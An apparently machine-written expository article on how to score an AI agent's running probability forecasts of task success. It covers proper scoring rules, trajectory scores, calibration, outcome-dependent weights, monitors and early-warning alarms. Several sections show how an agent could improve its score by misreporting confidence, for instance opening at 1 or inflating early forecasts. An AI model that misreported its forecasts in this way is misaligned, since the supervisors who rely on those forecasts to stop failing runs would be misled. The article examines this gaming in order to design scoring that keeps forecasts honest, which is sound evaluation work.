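# Scoring an AI agent's running forecasts of task success

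## What a running forecast of task success is

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a search engine or a web browser, and works through a task in steps. At each step it reads the result of its last action and chooses the next one. A simple question may take five steps and a software repair fifty or more, and agents often fail at both. A run that is likely to fail may be worth stopping, restarting or handing to a person, so whoever oversees it would like to know how it is going before it ends. In a running forecast, the agent or a monitor gives a probability after every step that the task will succeed.

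Such forecasts are harder to judge than daily weather forecasts. Each weather forecast can be checked against that day's weather, but an agent on a thirty-step task makes thirty forecasts that can only be checked against one outcome.

### Runs, prefixes and outcomes

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The prefix at step t, written H_t, consists of the task description and everything the agent has read and done by then. When the run ends, a grader records the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The running forecast F_t is the forecaster's stated probability at step t that Y = 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses this notation and stresses that F_t may fall as well as rise. A good forecaster lowers it after a damaging action and raises it after a useful find.

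The grader matters because every score takes Y as the truth. For coding tasks, the grader is typically a set of tests. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used a second language model as the judge. It agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on the sample they checked, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have lost points because of the judge's mistakes.

F_t may use only what has happened by step t, a rule that is easy to break by accident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, but those points can't be located until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, count turns from the start instead, because a checkpoint at a fixed fraction of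 the run reveals information about its final length.

### The true success probability

If F_t is a probability, there has to be a right answer for it to approach. That target is

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

the chance of success given the history so far. One can picture it as an experiment. Save the run at step t, let the agent carry on to the end, and record whether it succeeds. Then return to the saved state and do the same again, many times over. The share of continuations that succeed is q_t. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) estimates the same quantity for steps of reasoning, under its name from reinforcement learning, the value of a state.

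The estimate is rough when there are few continuations. If q_t is 0.8 and the experimenter runs ten continuations, the standard error is about 0.13, so seven or nine successes would be unsurprising. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends that a model learning from such data treat them as counts (eight successes in ten tries) rather than take the observed ratio as the true probability.

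Raghu and colleagues carried out the experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several linked facts. They took 100 runs that had used up their limit of seven steps without an outcome, and resumed each one up to ten times. 87 of these runs had at least five usable continuations. Their estimated chance of success averaged 0.24, but few were near that average. 68% never succeeded, while 23% succeeded more than half the time. Some of the runs that never succeeded may still have had a small chance of success, because with about nine continuations, a run whose true chance is 0.1 would fail in all of them 39% of the time. Still, runs that had stopped at the same step plainly differed a lot in how likely they were to succeed.

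The same experiment shows how much q_t depends on the step budget. If a run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, q_t is zero for all 87 prefixes at that point, but if the agent is allowed to continue, q_t averages 0.24 over the same prefixes. Raghu and colleagues fixed their budgets in advance, at 7 steps for HotpotQA and 50 for Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. A forecaster would have needed the budget to identify the event it was forecasting.

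q_t depends equally on what the agent will do next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that a success probability is relative to the agent and the grader, since another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task. Hand a half-finished repair to a stronger agent and the chance of success goes up, though the history is the same. If a supervisor steps in whenever the forecast drops below 0.3, the runs no longer continue in the way that q_t supposes. So q_t answers a narrow question: how often would this agent, left to itself under these rules, succeed from here?

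The experiment also requires restoring the environment exactly, which may be impossible on a live website. For such cases, Raghu and colleagues suggest fitting a model to prefixes whose continuations are known, and keeping it separate from the forecaster being tested.

### Confidence in a step and confidence at the end

An agent can be rightly confident in its current step even when the task is going to fail. For example, it may open the right file for a repair that also needs a password it will never get. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reward models, which rate a step by itself, from value models, which rate what the step contributes to eventual success. Running forecasts belong with value models because they also concern eventual success.

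Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, goes further and argues that on long tasks the correctness of a single step is ill-defined, because many routes lead to the goal. That seems too strong as a general claim, since deleting the user's only copy of the data is wrong on any route. But the grader already labels the outcome of every run, whereas labelling each step would take a separate judgement.

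Much of the earlier work on confidence in language models concerned single answers. One such measure is the probability a model gives that it knows the answer to a question. Kaddour and colleagues replace this with the probability that an agent will succeed at a task, given the information available at the time. That information is the task and the code repository before the run, and it also includes the finished patch afterwards.

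A confidence stated at the end of a run is therefore also a forecast, with only one entry. Zhang and colleagues compute this confidence from 48 features of a finished run, most of which describe how the probabilities the model gave to its own words varied within and across steps. The result helps a user decide whether to accept the agent's work, but it comes too late to save any effort on a failed run. Some of the features, such as the total number of steps, aren't available until the run ends. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same kind of features, computed from the part of the run completed so far, could support a forecast during the run.

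### Who issues the forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent for one. Hathidara prompts the agent to write an action on one line and, on the next, a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole episode will succeed. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the number may not be informative. When the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, its first-step forecast was exactly 0.50 on all 64 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

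A probe computes the forecast from the agent's internal state. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fit a separate logistic regression for each of the first six rounds to convert the activations at the last token of each action into a probability of failure, 1 − F_t. The method requires access to the model's activations and finished runs for training; they used 800 runs for each pairing of agent and environment.

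An outside monitor can use only the agent's visible behaviour. Ruan and colleagues built one that takes little compute, to compare with their probe. It uses five quantities: the average log-probability of the tokens in the current round, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the prefix, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error message. A monitor can also be a language model. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent built on the same base model as the one doing the work, which falls somewhere between self-report and outside monitoring.

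Any of these sources can be evaluated in the same way, provided its signal is converted to a probability of success. To use the probability a model gives to its own tokens, someone must first fit a curve that maps it to observed success rates. The sources differ in what they can see. A monitor that sees only part of H_t can at best give the success rate among all the runs that look the same to it, which may differ considerably from q_t for the run at hand.

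### An example with two checks

Suppose an agent repairs a certain bug in half of its attempts, so its probability of success starts at 0.5. It makes two checks along the way. The first moves the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. From 0.8, the second check moves it to 0.95 with chance 0.8 and to 0.2 with chance 0.2. From 0.2, the second check moves it to 0.05 with chance 0.8 and to 0.8 with chance 0.2. The attempt then succeeds or fails. These are the expected results for 1,000 runs:

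| Probability after first check | Probability after second check | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 400 | 380 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |

The probabilities in the table are values of q_t, and a truthful forecaster reports them as F_t. In one run in five, the probability reverses direction at the second check, and 100 of the 500 successes come from runs whose probability was 0.2 after the first check. Each value is the probability-weighted average of the values that can follow it. For example, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

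### Measures for a single forecast

The standard measures use one forecast per run, so this example uses the one after the first check. The truthful forecaster gives 0.8 in 500 runs, of which 400 succeed, and 0.2 in the other 500, of which 100 succeed.

Brier loss is the squared difference (F − Y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, which averages to 0.16 over the runs in which the forecaster says 0.8; the forecasts of 0.2 average the same. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states F, the expected loss is

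q(1 − q) + (F − q)².

The forecaster cannot affect the first term. The second term is zero only when F = q, so an honest forecast is the only optimal one. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

The log score also has this property. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The truthful forecaster averages −0.50 after the first check. The log score has no lower limit, whereas Brier loss cannot exceed 1. If a run fails, a forecast of 0.99 scores −4.6 and a forecast of exactly 1 scores minus infinity.

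Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error measures how far a forecaster falls short of it. The version in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) sorts the forecasts into ten bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. The truthful forecaster has an error of zero. An overconfident forecaster that says 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 has an error of 0.10, and its Brier loss rises to 0.17.

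A forecaster that forecasts 0.5 for every run also has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't help anyone decide which runs to stop. It lacks resolution, the extent to which forecasts separate cases with different success rates. One way to measure resolution is the average squared distance between the success rate in each group of runs and the overall rate. The truthful forecaster's resolution after the first check is 0.3², or 0.09, while the constant forecaster's is zero. Brier loss reflects both calibration and resolution. It is 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 for the truthful one, and the difference is the truthful forecaster's resolution of 0.09.

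AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the first check it is 0.80. The overconfident forecaster also scores 0.80, because adding 0.1 to every forecast doesn't change their order. The added 0.1 may not matter for choosing the worst tenth of runs to review, but it matters a lot for a rule such as "stop below 0.25", which would stop the low runs under the truthful forecaster and none under the overconfident one.

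AUROC can also mislead when the runs come from many tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two repair tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one, has an AUROC of 0.90. Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same agent, so this predictor gets 0.50. The average across tasks leaves out those that the agent always solves or always fails. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of success–failure pairs, while Hathidara, who compares steps, weights all tasks equally.

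### From one forecast to a sequence

When these measures are applied to every forecast in a run, longer runs count more. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its ALFWorld runs, but only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs, because the failures went on for longer. A constant forecast of 0.06 would look almost perfectly calibrated over all steps, but it would be far too low at the start of every run. Scoring a sequence of forecasts therefore also requires a view of what makes a sequence good, and there are four main views.

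On the scoring view, each forecast should be close to the true probability of success at the moment the forecaster makes it. Each forecast is scored with a proper rule, and a weighted sum of these scores gives a trajectory score. On the early-warning view, forecasts are for someone who has to stop bad runs, so what matters is whether they fall far enough to raise an alarm while there is still time to act, and how often they do so in runs that would have succeeded. On the timing view, an overseer needs to know when the run will end as well as how, which a probability of eventual success leaves out. This calls for a hazard, the chance of finishing or failing at each step. On the revision view, changes from one forecast to the next should follow the evidence, so that nobody could predict the direction of the next change from what is already known, as in the example, where the sequence is a martingale.

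## Scoring every forecast with a proper scoring rule

Under the scoring view, every forecast should be as close as possible to q_t, the true success probability at that moment, because the evaluator can't know which forecast someone will act on or what threshold they will use. One supervisor might stop every run whose forecast falls below 0.25, because finishing it would cost more than a one-in-four chance of success is worth. That rule makes sense only if a forecast of 0.25 means a one-in-four chance. Another supervisor with cheaper computing might stop runs only below 0.1, and a third might look at step 3 of one run and step 30 of the next.

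This requirement is stronger than ranking runs correctly or being right on average. An evaluator can check it without knowing q_t, with a proper scoring rule, an old idea from weather forecasting.

### From weather forecasts to agent runs

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists couldn't agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. He used the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A weather forecaster issues a new forecast each day, and the Brier loss is the average of these squared differences over the days.

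In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) built a general approach to statistics on the same practice and called it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". *Prequential Analysis* summarises the approach as judging a forecasting method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with the outcomes that follow. No outcome is used to make its own forecast, which removes a common source of overly favourable results.

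An agent's running forecasts are sequential in this sense, but they all concern the same outcome. Forecasting tournaments have the same structure, since a participant may revise a forecast about one event for months. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, GJ Open computes a Brier score for every day on which a participant has an active forecast, carries old forecasts forward until the participant changes them, and averages the daily scores. Its scores are twice the Brier loss in this section because it adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Metaculus, another forecasting platform, also averages over time but uses scores derived from the log score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecast that stands for an hour counts for one twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day.

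### The trajectory score

Raghu and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Their Trajectory Proper Score for a run of T steps is

TPS = w_1 S(F_1, Y) + w_2 S(F_2, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

where S is any strictly proper score for a single forecast and the weights w_t are positive numbers that the evaluator chooses. Higher is better, so with Brier loss S is −(F − Y)². The weights usually add up to 1, which makes the trajectory score a weighted average. They let the evaluator give more importance to some steps, for example early ones, when there is still time to rescue the run.

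Not every choice of S rewards honest forecasts. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute score, 1 − |F − Y|, as an example of an improper rule. If the true probability is 0.8, an honest forecast earns 0.68 on average, but a forecast of 1 earns 0.80, so a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The paper also lists the zero-one score, which gives a point whenever the forecast is on the right side of 0.5. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. With the same true probability, forecasts of 0.51, 0.8 and 1 all earn the same average score, so a forecaster has no incentive to choose the honest one.

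### Why honesty is the only best policy

Scoring thirty forecasts against one outcome does not distort the agent's incentives, though it may seem to count the same evidence thirty times. The five-step proof that the trajectory score is strictly proper shows why.

1. Fix a step t and a history H_t. The forecast F_t may depend only on that history, so it is now a fixed number. The outcome is still uncertain, and it is a success with probability q_t.

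2. Given this history, the expected score of the forecast is q_t S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_t) S(F_t, 0). Because S is strictly proper, this expression is largest when F_t = q_t and smaller for every other forecast. Call the shortfall R_t. It is never negative, and it is zero only for the honest forecast. With Brier loss, R_t = (F_t − q_t)².

3. Average over all the histories that could arise at step t. An average of numbers that are never negative is itself never negative.

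4. Multiply the average shortfall at each step by w_t and add up the steps. The total is the difference in expected trajectory score between the honest sequence and the sequence the forecaster gave. It can't be negative, so no sequence beats the honest one.

5. If the total is zero, every term in it must be zero, because none of them can cancel another. As every weight is positive, this happens only if F_t = q_t at every step, apart from histories that have no chance of arising.

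The argument doesn't require the forecasts or their errors to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its terms are dependent. However, the shared outcome within each run does affect precision. A thousand forecasts from twenty runs contain only twenty outcomes, so an evaluator who wants error bars has to resample whole runs.

The second step also lets us compare two forecasters without knowing the true probabilities q_t. The expected Brier loss at one step is the shortfall R_t plus q_t(1 − q_t), and the second term is the same for every forecaster who sees the same history. It therefore cancels when we compare two such forecasters on the same runs. The difference in their average losses estimates how much closer one is to the true probabilities, even though each run supplies only a single success or failure.

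The proof is valid only if the weight doesn't depend on how the run turns out, a condition that becomes important below. Without it, the fourth step couldn't multiply the weight by an average that has already been taken.

### The score at work

In the example with two checks, the truthful forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25 at the start, 0.16 after the first check, and 0.07 after the second. The 0.07 is an average over the 1,000 runs, of which 800 have a forecast of 0.95 or 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.0475, and 200 have a forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.16.

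Here are the expected losses of this forecaster and three others, with equal weights for the three forecasts:

| Forecaster | At the start | After first check | After second check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Ignores the second check | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

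The forecaster that always predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 on each forecast when the run succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. Half of the runs succeed, so its average loss is 0.41 at every step. Always predicting 0.5 would have lowered the average loss to 0.25, but the forecasts would have been equally uninformative.

Single runs can give the opposite impression. In every successful run, the forecaster that always says 0.9 has a lower loss than the truthful one, so it scores better in half of all runs. Some runs look bad after the first check, recover at the second and succeed. In these runs, the truthful forecasts are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, with losses of 0.25, 0.64 and 0.04, while the other forecaster loses only 0.01 each time. The trajectory score for one run is therefore weak evidence of how good the forecaster is, because strict propriety only guarantees that truthful forecasts do best on average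 over many runs.

The truthful forecaster's falling losses also show that a good score partly reflects how much information is available. At the start, no honest forecaster could do better than 0.25, because nothing known yet distinguishes the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. Comparing the average score at step 2 with the average at step 20 therefore mixes differences in the forecaster's skill with differences in the information available at each step.

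### What calibration error leaves out

Calibration error, a popular alternative, is zero for the first three forecasters in the table, even though one misses half of the evidence and another misses all of it.

Trajectory calibration error, the version used for agents, reduces each run's forecasts to one number, such as their average, and then bins the runs by that number. Raghu and colleagues prove that this measure cannot detect lost resolution, using a case in which a constant forecast and the truth both have zero error.

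Calibration error can also miss a subtler loss of information. Suppose there are two bins, below and above 0.5, and after the second check a forecaster reports the average true probability in each run's bin instead of the run's own probability. The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.2 become 0.08, and those of 0.8 and 0.95 become 0.92. Calibration error remains zero, but a supervisor can no longer tell the runs with a 20% chance from those with a 5% chance. Brier loss rises from 0.07 to 0.0736.

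Calibration error still helps to explain a high Brier loss, since a simple curve can often repair poor calibration but can't supply missing information. When each run has a single forecast, the usual method is to split the Brier loss into calibration and resolution. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual splits don't carry over readily to forecasts that people update over time and that are weighted unequally. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by splitting the loss separately at each step, across all runs still in progress at that step. In the example, resolution is then 0 at the start, 0.09 after the first check and 0.18 after the second.

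### Why one number per run isn't enough

Another common practice is to reduce the sequence of forecasts to one number, such as the last forecast, the mean or the minimum, and apply a proper score to that. Brier loss is strictly proper for the number it scores, but a forecaster can often improve that number by misreporting the forecasts used to compute it.

If only the last forecast is scored, an agent could report a success probability of 1 at every earlier step, then give its true estimate at the end, and score exactly as well as an agent that had been honest throughout. Being honest throughout still maximizes an agent's expected score, but the score doesn't discourage misleading earlier forecasts, which a supervisor might rely on during the run.

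The mean is worse, because an agent can improve its expected score by exaggerating. Suppose that scoring in the example ends after the first check, so there are two forecasts. An honest agent forecasts 0.5 and then either 0.8 or 0.2, so its mean is 0.65 or 0.35. After the check, the best number to submit would be 0.8 or 0.2, but the earlier, less informed forecast pulls the mean towards 0.5. The agent can partly offset this by forecasting 1 instead of 0.8, and 0 instead of 0.2. The mean is then 0.75 or 0.25, and the expected loss drops from 0.1825 to 0.1625.

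When the minimum forecast is scored, an agent can lower its expected loss by opening too high. An honest agent that opens at 0.5 and then moves to 0.8 or 0.2 has a minimum of 0.5 or 0.2, because the opening forecast still counts when the run improves. An agent that opens at 1 and then reports honestly has a minimum of 0.8 or 0.2, the correct probability in each case. Its expected loss is 0.16, against 0.205 for the honest agent. Raghu and colleagues give similar counterexamples for the mean and the minimum and extend the argument to weighted means. The trajectory score avoids the problem by scoring each forecast first and then averaging the scores.

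Collapsing a run's forecasts into one number is a problem when that number's score is used as evidence that the running forecasts can be trusted. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a model reads the transcript of a whole run, up to the agent's final action, and judges once whether the run succeeded. An ordinary Brier loss is the right score for that single forecast. A collapsed number may also be good for sorting runs. On Tau2-Bench, Raghu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.628 from the mean of the agent's stated confidences and 0.536 from the last one, so the mean would have been the better choice for deciding which finished runs to review.

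### A test on customer-service tasks

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice by running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on Tau2-Bench. The agent had to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each action. It attempted 90 customer-service tasks from airlines, shops and telecoms companies, most of them several times. Of the 278 runs, 201 ended in a clear success or failure, and 44.3% of those were successes.

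The agent's confidence hardly reflected this, as its answers clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Raghu and colleagues therefore recalibrated them with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to observed success. They split the runs into two halves, fitted a curve on each and applied it to the other, so that no run's outcome influenced its own forecasts. The curves turned 0.90 into about 0.33, 0.95 into 0.34 and 1.00 into 0.47.

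The results depend strikingly on the measure:

| Forecasts | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated by the agent | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.543 | −6.351 |
| Recalibrated | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.243 | −0.679 |
| Always the overall success rate | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.247 | −0.687 |

In this table, the Brier loss and log score are trajectory scores. Recalibration raised the log score by 5.67 nats (the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms), about 43 times the standard error of the change. AUROC fell by 0.010 in the direct comparison, about 0.3 standard errors. Recalibrating with a single rising curve would have left AUROC unchanged. It changed only because the two halves had slightly different curves.

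To check whether the gap was specific to Platt scaling, Raghu and colleagues changed the scale of the forecasts in five ways while keeping their ranking fixed. One rescaling squeezed all forecasts into the range from 0.4 to 0.6 without using any outcomes. AUROC was identical in every case by construction, while the log score varied by 5.7 nats.

The size of the log-score gain depends heavily on where forecasts are capped. To keep the log score finite, Raghu and colleagues capped all forecasts at 0.999999 before scoring, so a stated confidence of 1 in a failed run has a loss of 13.8 nats. A cap of 0.999 would have halved that loss to 6.9 nats and made the improvement much smaller. Brier loss is finite without a cap, and it shows a less extreme difference in the same direction, with the agent's own confidences having more than twice the loss of a constant forecast.

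After recalibration, the forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than always giving the overall success rate. The recalibrated forecasts gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 0.507, compared with 0.503 for the constant forecast. So recalibration removed the harm done by overconfidence, but the forecasts contained little information beyond the overall success rate. Calibration error would not have shown this, because the constant forecast has a lower calibration error than either the original or the recalibrated forecasts.

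On Tau2-Bench, Raghu and colleagues also tried four other signals derived from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. After recalibration, none beat the constant forecast by more than about 0.002 nats. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.70, but after recalibration it was only 0.011 nats better than the constant. Confidence can rank runs moderately well and still improve the probabilities very little, particularly when most runs succeed, as 84% did on StrategyQA. A better recalibration method might gain somewhat more, because Platt scaling fits one curve to all steps and can't adjust for the chance of success at a confidence of 0.95 differing between step 2 and step 20, as it may.

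The wording of the Tau2-Bench prompt limits what the test shows about the agent. On StrategyQA and HotpotQA, the prompt defined confidence as the probability of eventually solving the task. The Tau2-Bench prompt, as printed, has no such definition and requires only a number between 0 and 1 and a sentence of explanation, so the agent may have been stating its confidence in its current action instead. The poor score shows that these numbers shouldn't be read as probabilities of success, but it doesn't show that the agent misjudged its chances.

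The choice of runs could also bias the results. Seventy of the 77 excluded runs ended in a tool error, and if such errors are more common in runs that are going badly, the remaining 201 are not a fair sample. Runs that hit the step limit need a separate score, which is part of the question of timing, but only one run here hit the limit.

### How the weights can spoil the score

Weights look like a matter of taste. Raghu and colleagues suggest equal weights if every step matters equally, front-loaded weights if the forecasts are for early intervention, and back-loaded weights if late confidence matters most. Their default is front-loaded:

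w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)).

In a three-step run, this gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weights depend on T, which for a completed run is the number of steps it took. Nobody knew that number when the agent made its first forecast. If successful runs tend to be shorter than failed ones, the weight on that forecast depends on the outcome, and the fourth step of the proof fails.

Raghu and colleagues don't work out what a forecaster should then say, but the derivation is short. Given the history at step t, the expected weighted score of a forecast F is

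E[w_t Y | H_t] S(F, 1) + E[w_t (1 − Y) | H_t] S(F, 0).

Now define

r_t = E[w_t Y | H_t] / E[w_t | H_t].

Dividing the expected score by E[w_t | H_t], which doesn't depend on F, leaves r_t S(F, 1) + (1 − r_t) S(F, 0). This is the expected score for an event with probability r_t, so the best forecast is r_t because S is strictly proper. The difference r_t − q_t equals the covariance of w_t and Y given the history, divided by the expected weight. So the honest forecast, q_t, is best only if weight and outcome are uncorrelated given what the agent knows at step t.

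For a concrete case, suppose that successful runs end at step 5 and failed runs at step 20, and that an agent at step 1 believes each is equally likely. The front-loaded weight on its first forecast is 2/(T + 1), which is 1/3 if the run succeeds and 2/21, or about 0.095, if it fails. The best forecast is

(0.5 × 0.333) / (0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.095) = 0.78.

An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.5 can therefore lower its expected weighted Brier loss at this step from 0.054 to 0.037 by reporting 0.78. The numbers are invented but not extreme, since the success shares in Hathidara's ALFWorld experiment imply that failed runs were about four times as long as successful ones.

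The distortion also changes as the run goes on. Suppose the agent learns nothing during the first five steps, so an honest forecast would be 0.5 each time. The forecasts that score best under the front-loaded weights are 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.47. The agent would appear to be losing confidence even though its evidence hadn't changed.

Front-loading as such isn't to blame. Here are the best first forecasts for the same agent under the four schedules that Raghu and colleagues tested:

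| Weights | First weight if the run succeeds (5 steps) | First weight if it fails (20 steps) | Best forecast for an agent that believes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| Front-loaded, falling in a straight line | 0.333 | 0.095 | 0.78 |
| Front-loaded, halving at each step | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.51 |
| Back-loaded | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.93 |

Even equal weights depend on run length, since each forecast counts for a fifth in a five-step run and a twentieth in a twenty-step run. Using them as a robustness check therefore can't reveal the problem. The halving weights nearly avoid it, because the first forecast gets about half of the total weight however long the run lasts.

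### The same fault in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting platforms have had the same problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that the rule used by GJ Open is not proper for questions that can close early. Its example is an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and otherwise won't happen within the year. If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the whole average, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2 weeks out of 52. Someone who believes the probability is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% during those two weeks. The formula for r_t gives the same answer, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

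The distortion is smaller in Sempere and Lawsen's second example, where an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of the question's life and no chance after that. The best-scoring early forecast is 75%. They also point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts looked too high in this way. They don't think participants did this deliberately, and one question is weak evidence. But selecting people or methods by their scores could favour inflated forecasts even if nobody inflates them on purpose.

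*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) reports a 2011 proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Weighting by a run's length is a case of this whenever successful and failed runs differ in length and the forecaster can't yet tell how long the run will be.

Raghu and colleagues partly anticipate this difficulty. In a remark after their proof, they state that the theorem holds for a fixed length and fixed weights, and that when weights vary with length, it should be applied separately to runs of each length. This keeps the theorem correct, since first forecasts all have the same weight among runs of five steps. But in the case above, all of those runs succeed, so the best forecast for them is 1, while the best forecast for the twenty-step runs is 0. The restricted theorem would apply to an agent that had been told the run's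 length. An agent at step 1 doesn't know which group it is in, so the theorem doesn't cover its average score over runs of different lengths.

The effect of this on the Tau2-Bench results is hard to estimate without the lengths of the successful and failed runs. It can't plausibly account for the 5.67 nats, because the agent forecast 0.9 or more in runs that failed more often than not. But the margin of 0.008 nats over the constant forecast is so small that different weights might enlarge or remove it.

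### Weights that keep the score honest

Using only weights that are known at step t fixes this. The weight is then constant when we average over the possible outcomes, so r_t equals q_t and the proof holds again. Runs can still differ in length, because whether a run has reached step t is also known at step t.

When a Metaculus question closes early, the remaining days until its scheduled closing date count as zeros in the average score, so each day has the same weight whatever happens. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can only close early with a "yes". Without the zeros, a participant could improve their expected score by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast towards the end.

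For agents, the step limit can serve as the scheduled closing date. If the limit is 50 steps, every forecast gets a weight of 1/50, and a run that ends at step 5 contributes five scores and 45 zeros. In the case above, the first forecast then has the same weight whether the run succeeds or fails, and the best forecast is 0.5. The drawback is that long runs influence the result more than short ones, and on many tasks most long runs fail. An evaluator who wants to avoid this can use weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, without rescaling them to the length of the run. These weights add up to 0.97 after five steps and almost exactly 1 after twenty, so each run has nearly the same influence, and honest forecasts still get the best expected score. But forecasts after about step 5 hardly count. A third option is to score only chosen steps, such as 1, 5 and 10, and report each step separately for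 the runs that reach it.

The weights must not depend on the forecasts either. If confident forecasts counted for more, or a low forecast reduced the weight of later ones, an agent could improve its score by choosing forecasts for their effect on the weights.

With fixed weights, the constant forecast is also too weak a baseline. If failures last longer than successes, a run still going at step 15 is more likely to fail. A fairer baseline at each step is the success rate among runs that have lasted that long. In the case above, that rate is 0.5 up to step 5 and zero from step 6 onwards, so a forecaster could comfortably beat the overall success rate using only the step count.

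## Judging forecasts by how early they warn of failure

A forecast can help rescue a run only if someone acts on it while the run can still be saved. In the early-warning view, the quality of forecasts therefore depends on the alarms they lead to, which should come in time in failing runs and rarely in successful ones.

The strongest argument for this view is that a trajectory score rewards many forecast changes that make no practical difference. Suppose a supervisor stops every run whose forecast falls below 0.3. If the forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in a run that later fails, its Brier loss falls, but the run continues. If the forecast drops to 0.02 only at the last step, it gets an almost perfect score for that step, but stopping the run then saves nothing. An evaluator can give early steps more weight, but a weighted average still can't show how many failing runs the supervisor would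 have caught, or how many they would have stopped that would have succeeded.

### Alarms, false alarms and lead time

A monitor raises an alarm the first time its failure risk, 1 − F_t, crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Recall is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. A successful run that triggers an alarm counts as a false alarm even if its forecast later recovers, because the supervisor may already have stopped it. Lead time is the time between the alarm and a stated endpoint.

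In the example with two checks, let the endpoint be the outcome. An alarm after the first check then comes two stages early, and an alarm after the second check comes one stage early. The truthful forecaster gets these results at two thresholds:

| Alarm when the forecast is | Recall | False-alarm rate | Mean lead, detected failures | Mean lead, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.83 stages | 1.76 stages |
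| below 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 1 stage | 0.76 stages |

With the threshold at 0.3, the alarm goes off in 400 failing runs after the first check and in another 80 after the second. It also goes off in 120 of the 500 successful runs, and in 80 of those the forecast would have returned to 0.8 one check later. With the threshold at 0.1, the supervisor always waits for the second check, which interrupts only 20 successful runs but misses 120 failures.

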